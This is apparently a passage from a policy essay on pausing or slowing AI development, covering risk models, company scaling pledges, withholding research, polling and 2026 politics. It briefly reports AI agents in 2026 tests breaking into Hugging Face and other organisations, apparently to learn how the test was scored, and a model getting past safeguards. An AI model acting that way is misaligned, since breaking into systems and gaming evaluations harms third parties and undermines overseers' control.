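This changes quickly if AI is more dangerous than the participants thought. Keep the other risks at 14 points and suppose again that 20 years of research would halve the risk from AI. If that risk is 10%, losing five years of research costs 1.25 points and saves only 0.82, so delay is better. The two are equal when the risk from AI is about 6.6%, which is barely higher than the survey's figure. GiveWell also worked out how much AI risk would have to rise to cancel a five-year speed-up, for different views of its size:

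| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 58.82% |
| Three tenths as large | 19.61% |
| Equal | 5.88% |
| Three times as large | 1.96% |
| Ten times as large | 0.59% |

The last row applies to someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% and the risk from everything else at 5%. For that person, speeding up AI does more harm than good if it raises the risk from AI to even 50.3%. In a comment on the calculation, Tomasik put his own ratio of the two risks close to ten and concluded that, under the model, speeding up AI still did more harm than good.

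GiveWell had little confidence in the survey's numbers and listed many other problems. For instance, the risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. If a dangerous technology won't exist until 2060, and AI would arrive in 2050 anyway, bringing AI forward gives no extra protection against it. The model also leaves out who builds the AI. It is still useful for countering the assumption that delay has no downside, but it gives people who think AI is very dangerous little reason to hurry.

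Alexander made a similar comparison in 2023. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that the world would be dead or in serious decline within a century. If that second risk were 50% and spread evenly over the century, each year of delay would add half a percentage point of risk. If 20 years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year of delay would also remove half a point, and the two would cancel out. But Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so the first years of delay should add much less risk than later ones. He concluded that short, well-designed pauses could be worthwhile even though a permanent ban might be disastrous.

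### Promises to stop

Karnofsky, who had questioned the Singularity Institute's plans in 2011, later took a position between the pause campaign and its critics. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if development continued roughly as it was. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would immediately pause general improvements in AI and production of the chips most useful for large training runs. They would then allow progress in small steps, taking each one only when the risk of catastrophe was negligible, and this might take decades.

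He was much less sure about the partial pause that campaigners might actually get. He thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. An executive order that the next president would probably cancel seemed to him worse than nothing.

He therefore favoured *responsible scaling policies*, in which a company says what dangerous abilities it will test for and promises to stop if it reaches them before it has adequate safeguards. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a policy, because they don't expect it to stop anything soon. Companies could also try out rules that governments might later adopt. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

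Anthropic already had such a policy, but readers disagreed about what it required. One complained that it didn't specify when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Another replied that the conditions were very clear, since Anthropic had defined a level of danger by specific tests and promised to pause if it couldn't implement the safeguards for that level. Others thought some of the safeguards left too much to expert judgement and that the policy didn't specify how a pause would end.

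Anthropic then dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version of the policy, in force from February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense, because a company that pauses when its rivals are level with it may achieve little delay. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

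The revision seriously undermines the hope that companies will bind themselves. Anthropic was among the companies most worried about catastrophe, yet no law or court could stop it from weakening its promise. It was still willing to delay, and put off pretraining its next model that November even though rivals were not far behind. But a company that can rewrite its own promise can also end a delay it decides is too expensive.

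Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that containing the risks would require regulation, which should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. Anthropic's revision supports this view, but it also means that his compromise depends on governments being willing to act.

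## How much delay withholding research can buy

Whether researchers need governments to slow AI depends partly on how much delay they could achieve by withholding their own results. Many supporters of withholding and many supporters of a pause agree that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about how long a result stays unknown when its discoverer keeps quiet and how much slower the field moves in the meantime.

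### A simple model

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that would make the whole field 5% faster, and someone else would find and publish it six months later. These numbers, like the others in this model, are invented. If she publishes, the field does in six months what would otherwise have taken about six months and nine days. If she keeps quiet, it doesn't. Once the second discoverer publishes, the field moves at the same speed in either case, so the gap stops growing. Roughly,

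delay = time until rediscovery × speed-up = 182 days × 5% = 9 days.

Delaying the method by six months delays dangerous AI by only nine days, because the field meanwhile makes progress in many other ways.

Withholding a rare insight would buy more time. If nobody else would have found the method for five years, the delay is three months. If nobody can build dangerous AI without the method, which is the case that worried Soares, the formula no longer applies and the delay could be as long as the full five years.

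The number of competitors matters too. Suppose twelve other groups are each equally likely to find the method next, and together they would take six months on average. If some of them also agree to withhold it, the remaining groups take longer:

| Groups that would publish | Average time until one does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 months | 9 days |
| 6 | 1 year | 18 days |
| 3 | 2 years | 37 days |
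| 1 | 6 years | 110 days |

The first six groups to join add nine days in total, while the last two in the table add 73. If all twelve join, the delay lasts as long as the agreement does. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was an agreement of this kind. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, biologists kept to it even though they disagreed about whether it was necessary.

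All of this assumes that nobody uses a withheld method privately, as DeepMind could have done under Yudkowsky's plan for secrecy within companies.

### Nuclear fission

The best-documented attempt to withhold research began with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who started looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In such a reaction, a neutron (a particle from an atom's nucleus) breaks up an atom, releasing more neutrons that break up other atoms. By 1935 Szilard was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

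In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons can split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

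According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard and his friends then tried to persuade other physicists to hold back their results too. British physicists agreed to help, a group in Washington promised to withhold future results, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work, but Joliot refused.

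Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the French team's refusal to a letter that an American group had published before joining the plan. Weart, who had the team's recollections, gives a fuller explanation. The team disliked secrecy in principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They could also hardly believe that everyone would keep an agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. Even if everyone kept it, they expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

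The French also thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. An agreement between two laboratories might therefore have kept this result secret for some time. Weart suggests that the French would have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

Other results were easier to rediscover. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that they could build a self-sustaining reactor if they found a suitable material to slow the neutrons. None of them published this, and each country gained at most about eight months over the others by keeping it secret.

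Physicists continued to publish other work on fission for about a year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to review American papers with possible military uses. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to the committee, which advised them whether to print them. The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth considered it very successful at preventing publication, although physicists soon moved into war work and had few papers left to submit.

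In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to withhold a short paper on getting energy from the common form of uranium. Turner thought it was too speculative to do any harm. He withheld it, and his idea led to plutonium and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea in Germany that July. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the Californian group that discovered plutonium also submitted its findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war. APS News (2024) reports that the withheld papers appeared in 1946.

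A more promising example is the discovery in spring 1940 that carbon could slow the neutrons in a reactor. The Americans kept this secret. German physicists measured carbon themselves and got a discouraging result, probably because their graphite was impure. They relied instead on heavy water, which was much scarcer. The American measurements might have corrected their mistake. But the German project was small and far from producing a bomb, so the secret may not have changed much.

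Secrecy about fission research was also a clue that a bomb project existed. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and American physicists didn't respond. By early 1942 Flyorov had noticed that the leading fission researchers were no longer publishing in Western journals. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. According to an account quoted on a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of an American response was one of the foundations of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project. The blog also notes that the Soviet Union's pact with Germany gave Americans another reason not to reply. Soviet leaders were also receiving reports from spies, so Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive.

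Rivals could notice in the same way if an AI company suddenly stopped publishing. A group that has never published on a subject can hide a discovery more easily, because nobody expects it to publish.

After the war, some former Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against nuclear secrecy. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they argued that Soviet scientists could discover the same physics and that secrecy could at best slow them slightly. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did. It had help from spies and from knowing that a bomb was possible, which the United States had revealed by using two.

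### Models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation, so it released only a small version at first. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Outsiders trained their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, announced that he would release his, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His restraint made little difference, because in August two graduate students at Brown University released a replica of the full model, which they said had required about $50,000 of computing.

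GPT-2 is a weak test of whether withholding research slows capabilities, because OpenAI wasn't trying to slow them. It published a description of how the model worked and withheld only the weights, so any company that wanted to build something better had most of the information it needed. But the six months between the announcement and the replica give a rough idea of how long withholding a model delays others when everyone knows what to aim for and a student can afford to replicate it.

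Anthropic says it held Claude back from the public to avoid speeding up the field. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its success set off a rush of investment. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when it was no longer so far ahead of publicly available models.

If releasing Claude earlier would have started the same rush, Anthropic postponed it by perhaps half a year. That would be a much better result than withholding GPT-2 achieved, because Anthropic held back evidence of how popular a good chatbot would be, and nobody else provided it for several months. But a chatbot from a little-known start-up might have attracted far less attention. Anthropic is also the main source for its own motives, and may have had commercial reasons to wait.

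### Commercial secrecy as a test

Since then, the leading companies have become secretive for reasons that have little to do with safety. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, its training data or how much computing power the training used. If such secrets were hard to rediscover, companies that release their models' weights should have fallen far behind, since most of them have much less money and computing power than the leaders.

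In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best of these "open-weight" models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The researchers combined the results of many tests into a single score. For each day in the period, they found the last date on which that day's best open model would have matched the world's best model. They counted it as a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

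Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Companies don't always release their best closed models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

Results in particular fields also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. In its own cyber tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an earlier open model four to seven months behind. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months, so open developers seem to have been catching up, at least in cyber capabilities.

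The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the best models were as good as open models are now. An open developer might need much longer than four months to match today's best model, especially if it can't get enough chips.

Even with these corrections, the lag is less than a year. It reflects the combined effect of hundreds of secrets, so withholding a single idea probably gives a company a much shorter lead. But the lag is a poor estimate of how long a result would stay unknown if its discoverer told nobody, because the leading companies sell products based on their secrets.

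Competitors can collect a leading model's answers and train their own models on them, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes, but only if the model is released. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, and about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of one model's reasoning ability to another. The essay suggests that by training on a model's outputs, a company could match that model's broad abilities with several times less computing power.

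Knowing that something works also helps others reproduce it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several companies produced their own within months. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. If these discoveries had been kept private, the followers wouldn't have known that their efforts would probably succeed.

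But some of the lag has nothing to do with secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a competitor that learned every new method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If the whole lag is four to seven months, that leaves only one to four months for secrecy and the difference in computing combined.

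The comparison therefore suggests that a company that releases a product is unlikely to keep its methods secret for long. It is weaker evidence about a researcher who keeps a result private and never builds anything with it, since outsiders then have no product to study. There are few public examples of this, because the successful cases probably remain secret.

People worried about AI mostly care about when somebody first builds a dangerous system. A lag among open developers doesn't stop the leaders from using their own secrets to build one. Commercial secrecy may still slow the leaders a little if they have to rediscover one another's methods. Measuring this would require knowing how fast they would have moved if they had shared everything.

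### Christiano and Conjecture

People who do safety research that could also make AI more useful disagree about the same question. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety thought Christiano had done more harm than good.

Christiano argued that safety research adds little to capabilities because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and a much larger field is. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF without him once it became valuable, or used something nearly as good, such as training models to imitate well-written answers. He guessed that his work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. This is consistent with the simple model, since 0.3%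 of three and a half years is about four days.

He also thought that avoiding RLHF would only postpone progress. People would underestimate AI for longer, then invest more suddenly when they discovered what it could do. This would cancel most of the delay and make progress more abrupt. Belrose worried that a pause would also make progress more abrupt.

In February 2023, Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that a result that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure to try every promising idea.

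Conjecture's best example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a model to write out its reasoning first. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, discovered this early, but few others heard about it. Once it became widely known, companies trained their models to reason this way. The technique probably stayed obscure for about a year and a half, rather than the few years Conjecture claims, since GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 and Google researchers published a well-known paper on the technique in January 2022. Even a year and a half is a long time for something anyone with access to the model could have tried. The technique led to the reasoning models of 2024, so the speed-up was eventually much more than 5%.

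This is good evidence that someone else won't always find a result within months. It also suggests that a researcher can delay a technique simply by not drawing attention to it.

Conjecture's argument about compounding is less convincing. Conjecture reasons that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so a small early step makes a huge difference later. But suppose capabilities double every year and a new result puts the field nine days ahead. Five years later, nine days of progress is a much larger improvement, but every dangerous system still arrives only nine days sooner. If cheaper chips have made the field ten times faster by then, it could make up for a withheld result in less than a day, so the delay would be even shorter.

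An early result can have a larger effect if it attracts money or people that would otherwise have stayed away. One critic of Christiano thought RLHF had done this through ChatGPT, and estimated that the product's release had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The two agreed that this might be 2–5% of the year's total. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because much of the new money would go directly into building AGI. If releasing Claude earlier would have had a similar effect, these guesses also give a rough upper limit on how much delay Anthropic gained by waiting.

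They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to its convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. The critic pointed to Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that it seemed hard to sell. Others thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

Conjecture is right that small effects add up. Twenty people with as much influence as Christiano claimed for himself would bring powerful AI forward by about eleven weeks. But he guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done the most to speed up AI, and very few safety researchers have had that much influence. For most of them, withholding a typical result would delay powerful AI by hours or less.

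Conjecture also thought researchers should need overwhelming evidence before doing anything that advances capabilities, because money and prestige make it easy to believe arguments for doing so. Researchers should be suspicious of their own reasoning for that reason, but withholding safety research also deprives other safety researchers of it. If a result would speed up capabilities research by 5% and safety research by 10%, publishing it six months early brings dangerous systems forward by nine days and the means of controlling them forward by eighteen. In that case the researcher should publish. If someone else would have found the result in a month, both effects are a sixth as large, but publishing is still the better choice. If a result helps only capabilities, withholding it doesn't slow safety research, and the researcher can delay dangerous systems by a few days by giving up some credit.

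## Whether political will for a pause can be built in advance

A researcher who keeps a typical result private delays powerful AI by days at most. People who think safety work needs years therefore have to rely on governments, and they disagree about how to prepare them. Some expect that years of campaigning will build support that lasts until officials need it. Others think people accept drastic measures only after a frightening event, and lose interest soon afterwards.

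Both sides can find evidence, partly because "support" can mean several things. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on grocery prices. Even if millions of people vote based on their concerns about AI, officials may not act on those concerns.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans wanted slower AI well before the incidents of 2026. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes another poll, in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress.

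In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who developed several of the techniques behind today's models, as well as four other Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and half a dozen former members of Congress. Two people then working at OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

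Two days earlier the institute had published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said work on superhuman AI should either stop until someone proves the technology safe or never go ahead. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions with people who want a permanent ban, and the two groups might disagree about an actual bill. It also doesn't show whom respondents would trust to judge the proof, or what they would give up while they waited. The institute was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to want a large number.

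Later polls by organisations with less at stake suggest that the number wasn't a fluke, but that wording matters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults later that month, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

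Poll questions that mention a drawback are more useful. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten voters polled in December 2025 chose developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

But wanting slower AI is different from wanting a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People who want slower AI but still want the United States to stay ahead of China probably won't support an American pause that leaves China free to continue, though they might support an agreement that binds both countries.

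Concern doesn't seem to have faded between scares. Even before the incidents of 2026, 63% of voters in the Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. It is much harder to say whether advocacy produced this concern. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he mentioned *The Terminator* when the subject turned to AI escaping human control.

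### What voters care about

Agreement was therefore already high in 2023, and governments did little in response. Politicians also need to know whether anyone will vote on the issue. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 35% of adults named AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

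November's exit polls look much better for campaigners. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one where 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The two results are compatible, since a voter can consider several factors major, and the exit poll asked about data centres as well as AI. When CBS News (2026) asked voters for their single most important issue, the most common answers were the economy and the state of democracy.

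The data centres probably explain much of the difference. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit them, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. It also reports its own August survey of 1,000 adults, in which those who opposed a local data centre explained why. Of all respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the price of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

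These motives partly overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a House seat campaigning against local data centres and for a pause on AI development. But many voters who dislike the noise and the bills would be satisfied if a company built its data centre somewhere else, which would not slow AI.

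### Break-ins, a letter and some short pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents got attention without anyone having to campaign for it. But the public learned more about them because people worried about AI had set up METR years earlier to test systems like these. Without such a group, the public would have depended much more on the companies' own accounts.

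That same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to control the speed of frontier development. The signatories were asking governments to restrain their own employers, so company interest is a poor explanation. I think the letter more likely grew out of earlier advocacy than a sudden change of mind, because people in the industry had argued about extinction for years. The break-ins may have persuaded others. Drafts or signatures from before July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, would show how much of the effort was already under way.

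In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after another model got past its safeguards. Incidents best explain these pauses, because the companies had specific faults to repair and stopped some of the work that carried similar risks. They also had commercial reasons to avoid another break-in, which could lead to lawsuits and frighten customers.

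The pauses did not last. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that by November 19 both companies had new frontier models, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public that day. A company that paused without an incident of its own, or stayed paused after fixing the fault, would be better evidence that advocacy works. Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of November comes closer, because it covered a model that the company hadn't begun to train. But Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could afford to wait.

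### September 2026

On September 8 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), at least 22 elected leaders responded within 24 hours. Several were possible presidential candidates, such as Illinois governor JB Pritzker, who called for immediate action. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced the next day that he was signing two AI safety bills.

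A legislature can't write and pass two bills in a few days, so people in California must have prepared them long before Coxon resigned. His warning may have affected when Newsom signed them, or only how much he publicized the signing. The governor's schedule from early September would help show which.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

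Advocacy can't fully explain the essay, because Amodei had known the arguments since at least 2011, when he joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn, and had spent the years since building more powerful AI. The incidents and Coxon's resignation explain the timing better. Company interest could explain the content, because coordination would let Anthropic slow down without losing its position. Anthropic also had reason to look responsible two months before selling shares to the public. Company interest will look like a weaker explanation if Anthropic later supports a binding law that burdens it more than its rivals, and a stronger one if it supports only measures it has already adopted.

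President Trump refused to slow AI, arguing that China would gain an advantage. He also saw the industry as an engine for the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Two thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but that gave him little reason to change course, because he wasn't on the ballot and more people trusted neither party on AI than preferred the Democrats. Congress was also slow to act. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but by December they still hadn't agreed on a bill.

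After a summit on September 25, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Both governments have an interest in not mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, which would justify the channel even if neither wanted to slow down. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* noted in November that both were still refusing to slow AI through regulation. If they started discussing limits on training and ways to inspect each other's data centres, fear of AI itself would be a more plausible motive.

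Four days after the summit, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety auditors. The accord probably came that month because of the incidents, but much of its content is there because it suited the companies. Amodei and Altman had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and all the signatories had reason to prefer an accord to a law. The White House later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. Its response to any company that misses the deadline will show whether the accord restrains anyone.

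### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

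*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that legislators had drafted by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve, so the regulator could in effect order a slowdown. One of the bill's three sponsors is a Republican.

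Passing such a bill over Trump's veto would take two thirds of both houses. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so even with every Democrat in favor, the bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even then, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

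So far, political support seems to have lasted more than a few weeks. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, legislators were writing stricter bills than before. But new incidents also kept AI in the news. Banks, air traffic control and other networks failed in November, and people suspected AI-powered attacks. There was also a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China. We therefore can't tell from these months whether the concern would last without new incidents. Six quiet months would be a better test, especially of whether politicians who had promised action in September kept working on it.

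### From concern to a pause

One writer on AI governance has described three ways that concern might lead governments to slow AI. In the first, ordinary worries, especially about jobs, build up until politicians regulate an industry that voters dislike. Fear of extinction plays only a small part. The resulting rules might restrict how companies sell AI more than how they develop it.

In the second, officials become convinced that AI itself could kill everyone, perhaps after a frightening incident. In the third, they start from national security and conclude that any superintelligence would endanger their country, even one built there. They might then seek an agreement with China, or each side might threaten to sabotage the other's projects.

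Officials who learn that AI could be enormously powerful, but see China as the main danger, have a reason to race. On this account, a campaign that makes them take AI more seriously could leave the world worse off unless it also changes what they fear.

An incident won't by itself settle whether to pause AI development. After an attack by AI agents, one official may want to stop building such agents, while another may want stronger ones for defence. The argument over what an incident means may last only days or weeks, so the writer thinks campaigners should prepare people beforehand to see the AI as the danger.

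The events of 2026 fit parts of this account. The Hugging Face attack was an unusually clear warning because no terrorist or foreign government was behind it, yet Trump still talked about China. The Nvidia scandal was about China from the start, and Congress responded with proposals to tighten controls on chip exports. Those might slow Chinese developers but would not restrain American ones.

On this account, advocates can also prepare bills and explanations for the next incident, which doesn't depend on keeping millions of people worried. Some legislators had done this before July. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) mentions a bill from June 2026 that would require companies to report incidents involving models they use only internally.

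### A pause that nobody designed

Preparing for a pause is less valuable if the pause that passes is a bad one. This is the main worry in *Press Play To Continue* by Leicht, a critic who accepts for the sake of argument that AI may be catastrophic. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction.

Leicht doubts that such a bill can pass, because its supporters come from the populist left and right. Similar alliances have achieved little on issues such as capping credit card interest, and they make moderates nervous. Condemning a pause is also an easy way for moderates to show that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology. Democratic moderates attacked the data centre bill within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First".

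Leicht is more worried about what happens if a pause does pass. People who fear job losses or pollution have larger lobbies than people who fear extinction, so they would decide the details. Legislators would want a victory before the next presidential primaries and would leave the international treaty for later. But he thinks the treaty is the essential part. Without it, chips, money and researchers would gradually move to countries that hadn't paused, and democratic governments would lose their influence over AI.

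Supporters could answer that "gradually" is good enough. Leicht himself says that democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI. If an American pause came with export controls and rivals needed five years to rebuild that supply chain, the pause would gain much of those five years. Whether that is worth losing influence afterwards depends on how much safety researchers could do in that time. A pause without export controls would be much harder to defend.

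Leicht thinks the tactic campaigners often describe, in which a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable, won't work for AI. Adopting half of a climate activist's programme still cuts some emissions, but moderates who borrow from the pause movement will probably take up the popular worry about jobs and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

The SAFE AI Act is evidence against this last prediction, since its sponsors addressed the speed of AI development itself. It's weaker evidence that radicals helped them, because the break-ins happened before the bill and may have prompted it. The sponsors' staff could say whether the demand for a pause made the bill easier to write or whether they were reacting to the incidents. The bill also partly resembles Leicht's own plan, which is to start with transparency rules, then add independent assessment of AI companies, and finally pass narrow laws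 to fix whatever problems the assessors find.

Fist and colleagues also worry about clumsy laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Ohio voters have since passed such a ban. A state ban probably does little to slow AI if companies can build in another state. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still want the government to prepare by deciding what level of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed that line, the government would encourage them to move people and computing power into safety work and into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

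The difficulty of inspection is a serious obstacle to any agreement with China. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying what AI chips are doing. More funding for this work would be useful whether or not the public stays worried about AI, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on a pause.

Another proposal would make a pause harder to reverse. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models and make chips that can only run existing ones. If public support is brief, this has an advantage over a rule that the next president can cancel, because factories would need time to make the missing chips. But nobody has adopted the plan, and governments would still need enough support to impose it. They would also have to deal with the training chips that already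 exist.

### What protest movements can show

In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group had earlier called a national walkout for October 20. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Many of these partners are on the political left, which could make a freeze look like a Democratic cause. Republicans are already less likely to think AI is moving too fast.

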